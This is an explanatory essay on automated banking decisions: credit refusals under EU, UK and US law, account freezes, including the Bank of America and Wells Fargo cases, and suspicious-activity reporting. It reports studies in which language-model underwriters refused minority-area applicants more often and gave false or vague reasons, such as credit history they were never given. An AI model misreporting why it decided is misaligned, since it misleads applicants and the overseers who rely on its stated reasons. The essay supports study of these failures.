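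In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice largely stopped banks from avoiding the rule on "solely" automated decisions by buying a score from another company, having an employee read it and saying that a person decided. The case, C-634/21, concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant would lack protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the company that could explain it would owe her nothing under Article 22.

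The score in that case came from a separate company, and the national court had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The same reasoning would seem to cover a bank's own agent if employees nearly always follow its recommendation. Their agreement rate then becomes legal evidence, and a bank that records a rate of 99.8% may find it hard to argue that its loan officers make the decisions.

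A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month (case C-203/22). The operator refused her because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too weak. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

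The revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further for consumer loans. When a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can request human intervention, which includes an explanation and a review of the assessment. National rules under the directive were due to apply from November 20, 2026. The directive doesn't cover loans for a person's trade, so it would not apply to the electrician's van loan.

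The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Developers and lenders have duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, but these duties don't require a person to make each decision. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU limit on a credit agent.

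### United Kingdom: a person afterwards

The UK inherited Article 22 and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, removed the general ban. Lenders can now let software make significant decisions without fitting them into one of the old exceptions, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The lender must tell the applicant about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene.

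A decision counts as solely automated when no person had any "meaningful" involvement in it. Clicking "approve" on a list of refusals would probably not count as meaningful involvement, so the lender would still owe the applicant all four safeguards. But a British bank has less reason than a German one to pretend that a person decided, because it may lawfully let software decide.

### One application, from score to notice

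For example, the bank's model gives the electrician's application for a $20,000 van loan 177 points, which corresponds to a 6% chance of default. Applicants need 200, which corresponds to 5%. To choose which reasons to give him for the refusal, the bank compares his points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. The numbers are invented, but the CFPB accepts this method in its commentary.

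| Factor | His points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt relative to income | 38 | 61 | −23 |
| Savings | 22 | 35 | −13 |
| Missed payments in the last two years | 55 | 58 | −3 |
| Time in business | 62 | 50 | +12 |
| Total | 177 | 204 | −27 |

The two main reasons are his savings and his debt relative to his income. If he completed the application on March 2, a US bank has until April 1 to notify him. He is a sole trader with revenue under $1 million, so the bank may tell him of the refusal by phone, but he is still entitled to the reasons. The CFPB lets the bank name the factors without describing how or why each one counted against him. If the bank used a credit report, a different law requires it to disclose that and his credit score. Even if the bank lists what lowered his score, it must still give its own reasons for refusing the loan.

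Suppose the bank instead sends every application scoring between 170 and 200 points to a loan officer, who reads the applicant's file and refuses credit. The reasons given must then come from both the score and the officer's assessment. The commentary doesn't mention an AI agent doing the officer's job, but its general rule would still apply. If the agent read the applicant's bank statements and gave weight to two slow months, the notice should include "irregular income" as a reason.

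This is difficult for a language model, because the reason it writes down may not be what caused its decision. A bank can calculate the table above from its records, but asking the agent afterwards why it refused credit produces a plausible answer that may be wrong. Han's experiments with updated models suggest that rerunning the agent months later may not reveal the reason either.

In an EU country the same refusal would take a different course.

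| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| May software refuse him alone? | Yes | Only under an exception, such as necessity for the contract |
| When must the bank tell him? | Within 30 days of a complete application | GDPR sets no deadline for the refusal, but the bank must tell him that it decides automatically |
| What explanation does he get? | The principal reasons, in the notice or on request | On request, normally within a month, how his data led to the result |
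| Can he insist on a person? | Not under Regulation B | Yes, and he can contest the decision |

The European explanation could be more useful to the applicant because it can tell him what would have changed the decision,如 "With monthly repayments €150 lower, you would have passed", rather than just the reason for refusal, such as "Existing debt relative to income". But he has to ask for it, whereas many US applicants receive their reasons in the post without asking. Neither explanation helps much if the bank based the decision on a misread tax return, unless somebody shows him the income figure it used.

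### Do people refuse more fairly than machines?

In 2023, US lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants for the most common kind of home purchase loan, according to official figures cited in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). Differences in income, debt and credit history account for much of that gap, so researchers need a way to separate their effect from that of unequal treatment.

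In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022), the Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo compared human decisions with the recommendations of automated underwriting systems that don't use race. Applicants' recorded risk factors explained most of the gaps in refusal rates between white and minority applicants. A difference of one to two percentage points remained, and the automated recommendations indicated that risks missing from the researchers' data explained at least some of it. Loan officers' discretion therefore seems to have added little to the gap in recent mortgage lending. But the systems rely on credit scores and debts, which differ between groups, so they also recommended approval less often for minority applicants, and a person who follows their recommendations carefully will reproduce that gap.

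The evidence that online lenders discriminate less on interest rates has weakened. A 2019 working paper by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues compared the rates paid by minority and white borrowers of equal risk. It found that algorithmic online lenders discriminated about 40% less than face-to-face lenders, a figure that is still widely quoted. The published version, *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), found that the rate gap at online lenders was similar to that at other lenders for loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller only for some government-insured loans.

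Stronger evidence for automation comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, the US government's emergency loans to small firms during the pandemic. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) found that Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, their lending to Black-owned firms increased. The government bore the credit risk, so banks had no financial reason to turn away risky borrowers. The result is therefore good evidence of bias in human processing, but little evidence of how well software judges risk.

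None of these studies tested language models, which can react to anything in a file. In November 2026 Agarwal and colleagues published a test of four small open models on 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. The researchers copied each application and changed only the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income, to match a mostly white area in the same metropolitan region with nearly the same relative income. They then asked each model to approve or refuse each version.

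Three of the four models refused the minority-area version clearly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions, so a bank that audited only approval rates would have passed it. But when it refused both versions, it gave more reasons for the minority-area one and was much more likely to include "other", the vaguest code on the official list. For Hispanic areas in New York, it included "other" in 51.3% of cases, compared with 7.7% for the copies.

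Some of the reasons were false. A version of Llama trained for finance cited credit history for 52.6% of refused applications from Black areas in Georgia and 45.9% of their copies, although the researchers had given it no credit history. In a real notice, such a reason would break the rule that reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered.

Telling the models to be fair had mixed results. An explicit instruction to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but an instruction to act as a fair-lending examiner raised it to 14.1. A general fairness instruction made Qwen2.5-7B give fewer specific reasons to applicants from minority areas and use "other" more often. In an earlier test that stated applicants' race outright, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) found that an instruction to be unbiased eliminated the gap in approvals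 (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*). It may be easier for a model to ignore stated race than a fact that correlates with race, such as neighbourhood.

Banks shouldn't treat these percentages as forecasts for their own agents. Agarwal and colleagues tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. They gave the models no credit scores, so the neighbourhood may have influenced decisions more than it otherwise would, and they used a prompt format that most of the models weren't trained on. A lender could also leave the minority share out of the file, though an agent with access to addresses and bank statements could still find substitutes for it.

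This research does not show that either people or machines are reliably fairer. A fixed scoring model leaves less room for a loan officer's prejudice and lets a bank list every factor in the score. If a language model makes the judgement instead, prejudice can enter again, and the same biases would apply to every application. On present evidence, a lender has good reason to let an agent collect and check the documents while a fixed model calculates the score.

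### Applying again

A refusal looks easy to reverse because the lender can reconsider or the applicant can try another bank the next day. For a store card, the refusal may have no further consequences.

A refused mortgage is often harder to undo. A buyer who loses the mortgage a week before completion may lose the house to someone else, and a later approval won't get it back. If the buyer keeps the house but has to borrow elsewhere at 7% instead of 6.5%, a 30-year loan of $300,000 costs about $100 more each month, or roughly $36,000 over the full term. Searching for another lender can also lower the buyer's credit score slightly by adding recent credit inquiries.

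Applying elsewhere helps most when the next lender judges differently. If three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three refuse only one good applicant in a thousand. If they all follow the same system, all three refuse one in ten. US mortgages are closer to the second case than you might expect from the number of lenders. Han found that in 2021 the two largest systems made 90% of the automated evaluations, and that more than half of the lenders using such systems sent over 90% of their decisions through one system.

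*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) connects this pattern to "systemic exclusion", in which the same people face the same error wherever they apply, even if the system is accurate overall. Building models on a few shared foundation models could make this more common. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when many decision-makers adopt one algorithm, their decisions as a group can get worse even if the algorithm is more accurate than each one's old method. A lender can't detect this effect by testing only its own agent.

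A specific and true reason makes a refusal much easier to reverse. If the lender tells the electrician that his debt is too high for his income, he can dispute the figure, repay some of the debt or look for a lender that weighs it differently. If the lender gives the reason only as "other", he doesn't know what to dispute or change. Agarwal and colleagues' finding about vague reasons therefore bears on whether applicants can recover from a refusal, as well as on whether the first decision was fair.

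### Automatic approval, human refusal

Many lenders could let software approve applications but require a person to make every refusal. Approved applicants get what they asked for, and the lender can limit its losses by capping the size and number of automatic loans. Before refusing anyone, a person would review the application and may notice an error, such as the agent mistaking profit for sales. Mortgage lending already has a similar arrangement. When Fannie Mae's system doesn't approve a loan, the lender can sometimes underwrite it by hand.

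Whether it is worth having a person review a refusal depends on how much a wrong refusal costs the applicant. Suppose a review costs $30 and catches half of wrong refusals, 8% of refusals are wrong, and applicants recover 40% of their loss by applying elsewhere. If wrongly refusing a business loan costs the applicant $2,000, review prevents an average loss of $48 per refusal, which is more than the review costs. If wrongly refusing a store card costs the shopper $50, review prevents an average loss of $1.20. These figures count applicants' losses, and a lender that counts only its own will review fewer refusals.

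Automatic approval also harms some applicants. Someone who gets a loan they can't repay may lose more than someone who is refused one. Lenient approvals can also cause unequal treatment as easily as harsh refusals can. If the agent gives borderline applicants from one neighbourhood the benefit of the doubt, people who review only refusals never see those approved files and can't compare them with the refusals.

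The greater weakness of human review is that the reviewer starts with a file the software has already marked for refusal, with a score, a list of reasons and perhaps a finished letter. Confirming the refusal takes a click, while overturning it means writing a justification and taking the blame if the borrower defaults. Most of the files deserve refusal, so the reviewer tends to assume the next one does too. The reviewer then signs off without exercising much judgement, and under the SCHUFA ruling a European court might still call the decision automated.

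A reviewer who disagrees with an automated refusal may lack the power to reverse it. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises a case reported by The Markup, in which a mortgage applicant was turned down at the last moment. About 15 loan officers looked at the application, but none could resolve the problem because they lacked the authority to override the automated system.

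A lender can make it easier for the reviewer to disagree with the agent. It can show the reviewer the tax returns and bank statements first, ask for a provisional decision, and only then reveal the agent's recommendation and the score. It can mix in some applications that the agent approved, so that the reviewer doesn't expect to refuse every one. It also has to let the reviewer phone the applicant and approve the loan without a second signature. All of this takes longer than simply confirming the recommendation, so the lender has to choose where to spend the effort.

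The case for having a person decide is strongest when a refusal would make someone lose a house or a business opportunity before they could apply again, or when it rests on something an agent read or inferred, which no scorecard can confirm. A fixed model can refuse small, standard loans by itself if the lender gives applicants the true reasons and a quick way to reach someone who can change the decision. A US lender could offer access to such a person without waiting for a law to require it.

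## May an agent freeze a customer's account?

A rejected borrower can apply to another lender, but a customer whose bank freezes their account can't spend money they already have. Banks still need to act quickly when they suspect theft, because a thief can empty an account before anyone reviews the case. A reasonable compromise is to let an agent briefly hold a single payment and leave freezes and closures to people. Two US banks that relied on automated filters to freeze accounts later had to pay large sums as a result.

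### Four ways to stop money

| Action | Time the bank has to decide | Who bears a mistake | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline a card purchase | Milliseconds | The shopper, who needs another way to pay | Try again or use another card |
| Hold one transfer | Hours, sometimes days | The payer, and whoever is waiting for the money | Release the payment and cover any charges |
| Freeze an account | Minutes if money is leaving, otherwise longer | The customer, and everyone the customer owes | Lift the freeze, then repair each missed payment |
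| Close an account | Usually weeks or months | The customer, who needs a new bank | Reopen it, or move wages and bills elsewhere |

Software already declines card purchases by itself because no person could decide in the time a customer waits at the till. Hsu and colleagues note that the software can act only within pre-set rules. Without the software, the bank would have to approve every purchase and look for fraud after the goods had gone.

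A wrong decline is also easy to correct, because the shopper finds out at once and the next purchase gets a fresh decision. Blocking the card is a bigger step because it affects every later purchase. Hsu and colleagues put blocks and holds in the same class of action, so a bank using their list would have to separate the two itself.

A freeze stops all money leaving an account and often money coming in. Suppose a bank freezes an account on Thursday, April 30, and lifts the freeze on Monday, May 4. The interruption lasts only two working days, but the customer's rent and credit card payments fail on Friday, and the bank may turn away that month's wages.

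The same freeze in the middle of the month might have done the customer no harm. The harm depends on which bills fall due and whether the customer has money elsewhere. A bank can see regular payments in its own records, so an agent could check for upcoming rent before freezing the account, which a simple fraud filter doesn't do.

### Why most flagged accounts are honest

Fraud is rare, so even accurate software can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a bank screens 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The software flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 0.5% of the honest ones.

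| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 994,005 | 994,105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,895 flagged accounts, or about 15%, are fraudulent. A bank that froze every flagged account would lock out more than five honest customers for each fraudulent account it stopped, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise the software as about 99.5% accurate.

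Even if the software caught all 1,000 fraudulent accounts, the share of flagged accounts that are fraudulent would rise only to 17%. For that share to reach half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.09%.

A second check that uses new information helps much more. Suppose a phone call to the customer clears 90% of the honest accounts and mistakenly clears 10% of the fraudulent ones. That leaves 810 fraudulent accounts and about 500 honest ones, so 62% of the accounts still flagged are fraudulent. Running the same model again wouldn't achieve this, because it would mostly flag the same accounts.

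Checking every flagged account is also less work than it sounds. At 20 minutes each, 5,895 accounts take 1,965 hours, or about one employee's working year. A bank that flags that many accounts every month would need about a dozen people to check them.

A 15% chance of fraud may justify a one-day hold on an account without justifying a two-week freeze, because a freeze does more harm to customers who are honest. With 5.55 honest accounts for every fraudulent one, an action is worthwhile only if the loss it prevents on a fraudulent account is more than 5.55 times the harm it does to an honest customer. If a one-day hold costs an honest customer $20, it has to prevent more than $111 of fraud. If a two-week freeze costs $600, it has to prevent more than $3,330.

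### Bank of America: a filter instead of an investigation

During the pandemic, Bank of America ran prepaid cards on which 12 US states paid unemployment benefits. When cardholders reported transactions they hadn't made, the bank might compare the transaction's location with their address, check cash-machine camera footage or contact them. As these claims surged, the bank introduced an automated filter on September 28, 2020, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against it. If a claim met any one of three indicators, the bank rejected it without further investigation. For most of the next six months, it also froze the account, so someone who reported a theft could lose access to the rest of their money.

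By June 2021 the bank had used the filter alone to reject about 188,000 claims, and the filter had flagged claims from more than 100,000 cardholders. The frozen accounts couldn't receive new benefits either. Customers went weeks, sometimes months, without the money. Some missed phone and utility bills, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession. The bank also ran the filter on old claims from California and took back money it had already paid on more than 11,000 of them.

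In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, "which given the volume, is unmanageable". It went ahead with the filter and did not do that review.

The bank had no workable way to correct mistaken freezes. In California, customers generally had to prove their identity again through the state's benefits agency, which had answered and resolved only 1% of calls in August 2020. The bank hadn't told the agency that the freezes were coming, and its rejection letters didn't mention them. It made exceptions only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. In March 2021 it switched to a block that customers could lift by proving their identity to the bank.

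The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the OCC (2022) fined it $125 million. The bank also had to compensate customers for harm, which the CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A* (2022) estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings. The CFPB's order forbids it to reject claims on unemployment cards, or freeze those accounts, based solely on an automated fraud filter.

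### Wells Fargo: too large a response

Wells Fargo had employees review deposits that its system flagged as suspicious. But from at least 2011 until October 2016, the bank typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts too, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022). Customers couldn't access any of the money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned the balance.

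More than a million customers lost access to their accounts this way. The bank agreed to pay them over $160 million, at least $150 each, according to *CFPB Orders Wells Fargo to Pay $3.7 Billion*. The $3.7 billion also covers car loans and mortgages, and includes more than $2 billion in redress and a $1.7 billion penalty (CUInsight's *CFPB enforcement action against Wells Fargo orders billions in redress*). Like Bank of America, Wells Fargo neither admitted nor denied the findings.

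The CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter" in its press release, but the order suggests that a better filter would have solved only part of the problem. Even when the bank rightly suspected a deposit, it could often have held only that deposit instead of freezing the whole account. The order required the bank to use such less restrictive measures where they were reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. Wells Fargo (2025) announced in January 2025 that the order had ended.

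A human approver would not have fixed this, because even a careful reviewer will do too much damage if the only button on the screen freezes everything.

Banks can also be sued for doing too little. In December 2024 the CFPB sued both of these banks and JPMorgan Chase for letting fraud spread on the payment network Zelle. It dropped the case the following March, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Repeat Offender Enforcement Cases* (2025).

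### Thailand in 2025

In a more recent case, which involved no AI agent, Thai banks suspended about 10,000 accounts in a week in September 2025 under a rule for tracing the proceeds of online scams. A central bank official explained in Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) that victims take about 20 hours on average to notice and report the fraud, and by then the money has passed through many hands. The authorities therefore applied the suspensions broadly, which also froze the accounts of shopkeepers and street vendors who had done nothing but accept a payment.

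Officials insisted that banks were suspending only the suspect amount. Freezing a whole account required a police seizure order, according to The Star's *Thailand's Digital Economy and Society Ministry explains money trail suspension* (2025). But MLex's *Thailand's central bank freezes accounts in fraud crackdown* (2025) reported that some customers ended up with negative balances. A hold on money already spent could have that effect, so holding one amount can work like a freeze for someone with little in the bank. For example, if a vendor receives 5,000 baht from a scammer, spends it on stock and has 3,000 baht left, suspending 5,000 leaves the vendor with nothing to use.

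The number of mistaken freezes is in dispute. Banks released only 11 of just over 100 cases reviewed on September 14. An official said most of the others had a direct link to the fraudulent money, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025), but Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025) quoted the same official blaming the low number on "verification limitations". A link to the money doesn't prove guilt, since a food seller has one if a scammer buys lunch with it. Still, the Thai banks started from victims' reports, so a larger share of their suspects was probably guilty than if they had screened every account.

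The harm spread well beyond the suspended accounts, as shops refused bank transfers and people queued at cash machines. In January 2026 the central bank attributed unusually large cash withdrawals in September 2025 to fear of the freezes, according to Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026).

The authorities responded by requiring banks to release innocent customers' money within four hours, or one working day at most, down from three to seven days. Banks also had to tell customers about a suspension by text message or in their banking app. Suspensions already lapsed after seven days unless the police found grounds for a seizure. But draft criteria reported by Thairath would suspend all of an identified mule-account owner's accounts, at every bank, and freeze high-risk accounts before any victim complained.

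### UK rules on delays and closures

UK law limits how long a bank can hold a payment. Normally, the bank must get the payment to the recipient's account by the end of the next business day. Since October 30, 2024, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) have allowed a bank to delay a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The rule covers sterling payments within the UK that the customer has authorised, and the bank may use the delay only to make enquiries.

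If a customer orders a payment on a Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds. By then it must normally tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the customer needs to do. The delay can last until the end of Friday. The bank must cover any charges and interest the delay causes the customer, even if it was right to be suspicious and never makes the payment.

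These regulations don't require a person to form the suspicion, so a bank could let an agent place the hold. It is less clear whether an agent's score alone amounts to reasonable grounds, particularly if only 15% of the accounts with that score are fraudulent. If an automated freeze affects the customer seriously enough, it might also give them the same rights to human intervention as an automated credit refusal.

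Closing an account takes much longer than freezing one. For contracts made since April 28, 2026, a payment provider must give 90 days' notice, explain its reasons specifically enough for the customer to understand them, and say how to complain. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) sets these requirements. Customers with older contracts still get two months' notice, and the new duty to explain doesn't apply to them.

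The exceptions matter most for fraud software. A provider doesn't have to give notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used the account in connection with a serious crime, such as fraud. The government's first draft required reasonable belief, but firms objected that this standard would be too hard to meet, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025). Secrecy rules on suspicion reports can also prevent a bank from explaining its decision. A customer wrongly suspected of fraud may therefore get less protection than one the bank merely finds unprofitable.

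### US policy on refusing service

US federal law has no similar general requirement to give notice and reasons before closing a bank account. Recent policy has focused on banks' motives. On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14331, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. It directed regulators to look for banks that had turned customers away because of their political or religious beliefs or lawful business, and called for decisions based on individual, objective assessments of risk. It also told regulators to remove "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will make the bank look bad, from their guidance.

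In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a rule to stop their examiners from criticising banks over reputation risk. That December, the OCC reported preliminary findings that between 2020 and 2023 the nine largest national banks restricted services to some lawful industries or required extra approval to serve them.

The executive order makes it riskier for a bank to let an agent close accounts by category, though it doesn't require a person to decide and customers can't enforce it in court. If an agent learns that gun shops or cryptocurrency firms produce more fraud alerts and starts closing their accounts, the bank may look as if it is excluding a lawful industry. The bank would need evidence about each customer to show otherwise.

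### A hold that ends by itself

A safer design would be based on a principle found in both the UK and Thai rules, that a restriction should end unless someone justifies continuing it. An agent could hold a suspicious payment for up to 24 hours and immediately tell the customer how to respond. It could release the payment early if the customer confirmed it through a secure channel. Only a person could extend the hold, freeze the account or close it, and that person would need evidence beyond the agent's score.

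The agent must not be able to renew its own hold, because a series of one-day holds would amount to a freeze. The UK limit prevents this for any single payment because the four days run from when the bank receives the order, no matter how often the bank's suspicions change. A bank should also cap how much of a customer's balance the agent can hold, to avoid the problem the Thai vendors had.

To see how much difference this makes, suppose each of the 900 fraudulent accounts detected in the earlier example would otherwise cause a loss of $2,000. A one-day hold still costs an honest customer $20, and a two-week freeze costs $600. Reviewers spend $15 worth of time on each account. Before the holds expire, they freeze 80% of the fraudulent accounts and 5% of the honest ones.

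| | Freeze every flagged account | Hold for a day, then a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud prevented | $1.80 million | $1.44 million |
| Harm to honest customers | $3.00 million | $0.25 million |
| Cost of review | None | $0.09 million |
| Net result | −$1.20 million | +$1.10 million |

The figures are invented. With the other numbers unchanged, the second design does more good than harm as long as reviewers stop at least about 19% of the fraudulent accounts in time, so they don't need to be excellent.

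### What if the fraudster waits?

One argument for freezing an account with no end date is that it avoids several problems with temporary holds. Fraudsters can learn how long a hold lasts, so a thief who controls an account can attempt a transfer, wait a day and try again. A fraudster who has deceived a customer can coach them to reassure the bank. If there are more alerts than reviewers can handle, some holds will expire before anyone looks at them, and a gang could cause this deliberately by triggering hundreds of alerts.

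Time can also help the victim, though. If victims take about 20 hours on average to report a scam, as the Thai official said, a 24-hour hold gives many of them time to realise what has happened. When the UK government proposed its payment delays, the responsible minister argued that they would help banks reach victims and "break the fraudster's spell" (EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*). Delays work less well against investment and romance scams, in which the victim may believe the fraudster for months.

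When a hold ends, UK banks can also refuse the payment, normally giving reasons, as HM Treasury's policy note explains in a copy published by Addleshaw Goddard. The money then stays in the account, and the customer can use it for other things. If nobody reviews a hold in time, a bank might refuse a large transfer to a new recipient by default, but it should release rent to the usual landlord. Reviewers can start with the largest sums so they don't miss a large theft among many small alerts.

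Some fraud will still get through. In the example, it gets through on 180 of the 900 detected accounts and costs $360,000, but honest customers suffer about $2.75 million less harm than if the bank froze everyone. A bank can check whether this tradeoff is worthwhile by counting the holds that expire without review and the fraud that follows on those accounts. If the losses are high, it can hire more reviewers or lengthen the hold for the riskiest payments.

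Letting holds expire also shifts the burden of understaffing from customers to the bank. At Bank of America, customers caught in the backlog had their accounts frozen until someone dealt with them. If holds expire, the bank risks losing money whenever it falls behind, so it has a reason to hire. US law already puts similar pressure on banks over disputed transactions. According to the CFPB's order against Bank of America, a bank must finish investigating within ten business days, but can generally take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the customer with the disputed amount.

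An agent has no comparable reason to close an account by itself, because once a hold or a freeze has stopped the money, waiting a day for a person to decide does the bank very little harm. Closure may force the customer to find another bank, redirect their wages and explain to the new provider why the last one closed their account, so the person deciding should hear from the customer first wherever the law allows it.

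## Who should decide to report a customer to the authorities?

When a bank sends the authorities a suspicious-activity report (SAR), it must keep the report secret from the customer, who therefore can't complain about it as they could about a frozen account. US law makes the bank responsible for these reports but doesn't generally require a person to decide on each one, whereas UK law leaves the judgement to a named officer. Neither deals as clearly with the decision to close an alert without reporting anyone, where an agent's mistakes are harder to notice.

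### From alert to report

Suppose the owner of a US café deposits $9,400 in cash on Monday, $9,700 on Wednesday and $9,200 on Friday. Banks must file a routine report when a customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in one business day, and each of her deposits is slightly below that limit. Splitting up cash to avoid the report is a crime called structuring. She may be structuring, or she may just be depositing the café's ordinary takings.

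| Step | In the café owner's case | What an agent can do | What a person keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Monitoring software flags the three deposits | Usually nothing, because fixed rules raise the alert | Setting the rules |
| Triage | Is there an obvious innocent explanation? | Collect her history and recommend an outcome | Closing the alert or opening a case |
| Investigation | Do the deposits fit the café's past takings? | Compare records and point out gaps | Questioning her and weighing her answer |
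| Decision | Does the bank have reason to suspect her? | Recommend | Deciding |
| Narrative | Who did what, when and why it looks suspicious | Draft | Checking and correcting |
| Submission | The bank sends the form to the authorities | Fill in the form | Authorising the filing |
| Follow-up | Do the deposits continue? Do the police ask for more? | Gather new transactions | Deciding whether to report again |

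This division of work follows Hsu and colleagues' model design for an agent that handles alerts. PYMNTS's *Businesses Move to Rein In AI in the Shift to Autonomous Finance* describes a similar compliance agent, which gathers documents from sanctions lists and internal databases but doesn't file reports on its own. Han also separates recommending an outcome from closing or escalating an alert, and puts closing and escalating at a level where the agent acts only with approval.

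The design by Hsu and colleagues is a useful example of a limit that a bank can test. It covers retail customers and two patterns, structuring and the rapid movement of funds. It excludes terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, laundering through trade and complex shell companies, where the evidence is harder to interpret. The agent may look at customer data but not change it, and may not contact the customer or anyone outside the bank. It fails if it attempts a prohibited filing or invents a single fact in a narrative, however well it does on average. The approval lasts a month, or until the bank changes the model, the tools or the kinds of crime covered.

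### What US law requires

US banks send suspicious activity reports (SARs) to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the banking regulators, sets out the main test. A bank must report transactions totaling at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they meet any of several conditions, such as that the customer designed them to avoid a reporting duty.

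The café owner's deposits total $28,300, well over the minimum. But FinCEN explained that transactions near $10,000 don't require a SAR by themselves. The bank needs some reason to think she is avoiding the routine report, such as a remark to a cashier or a habit of splitting one day's takings.

The bank generally has 30 days to file a report after it first detects facts that may call for one. If it can't identify a suspect by then, it can take another 30 days. For facts detected on June 1, the deadlines are July 1 and July 31. The bank knows whose account this is, so its deadline is probably July 1.

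Two other answers in the same guidance reduce the work that banks had taken on. First, banks don't have to conduct a fresh review of a customer to look for continuing suspicious activity. FinCEN had suggested since 2000 that banks report such activity at least every 90 days, and many came to treat the review as compulsory. A bank that chooses to follow this cycle files its first report by day 30 and, if the activity continues, a second by day 150. Second, banks don't have to document a decision not to file a report. If they choose to, a short statement is usually enough.

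The U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* prohibits a bank and its staff from telling anyone involved in a transaction that they have reported it, or revealing information that would give the report away. An agent that can read suspicious activity report (SAR) files and also answer customers' messages could therefore cause the bank to break the law with one sentence. The simplest protection is to keep the agent that talks to customers from accessing those files.

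Many banks had responded to the rule by telling customers almost nothing. In September 2026, FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* clarified that secrecy covers the report, not the facts behind it. The bank may lawfully ask the café owner where the cash comes from before it decides whether to report her, and this may be her only chance to explain. It may also tell her that it is closing her account because of suspected fraud, even if she could guess from this that a report exists.

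A bank risks much more by reporting too little than by reporting too much. Under the U.S. Code, a bank that files a SAR isn't liable to any person for filing it or for failing to tell the subject. The government can still act against the bank. In August 2026 FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services for wilful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind SARs, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). It was FinCEN's largest penalty against a broker-dealer under that law.

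In April 2026, FinCEN proposed changing how it judges banks so that they can concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities (FinCEN, 2026). FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. The proposal also mentions AI among the tools a bank can use to show that its anti-money-laundering programme works (Paul Weiss, *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*). In June, two House Republicans urged FinCEN to let firms use AI throughout these programmes (Ripon Advance, *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI*, 2026).

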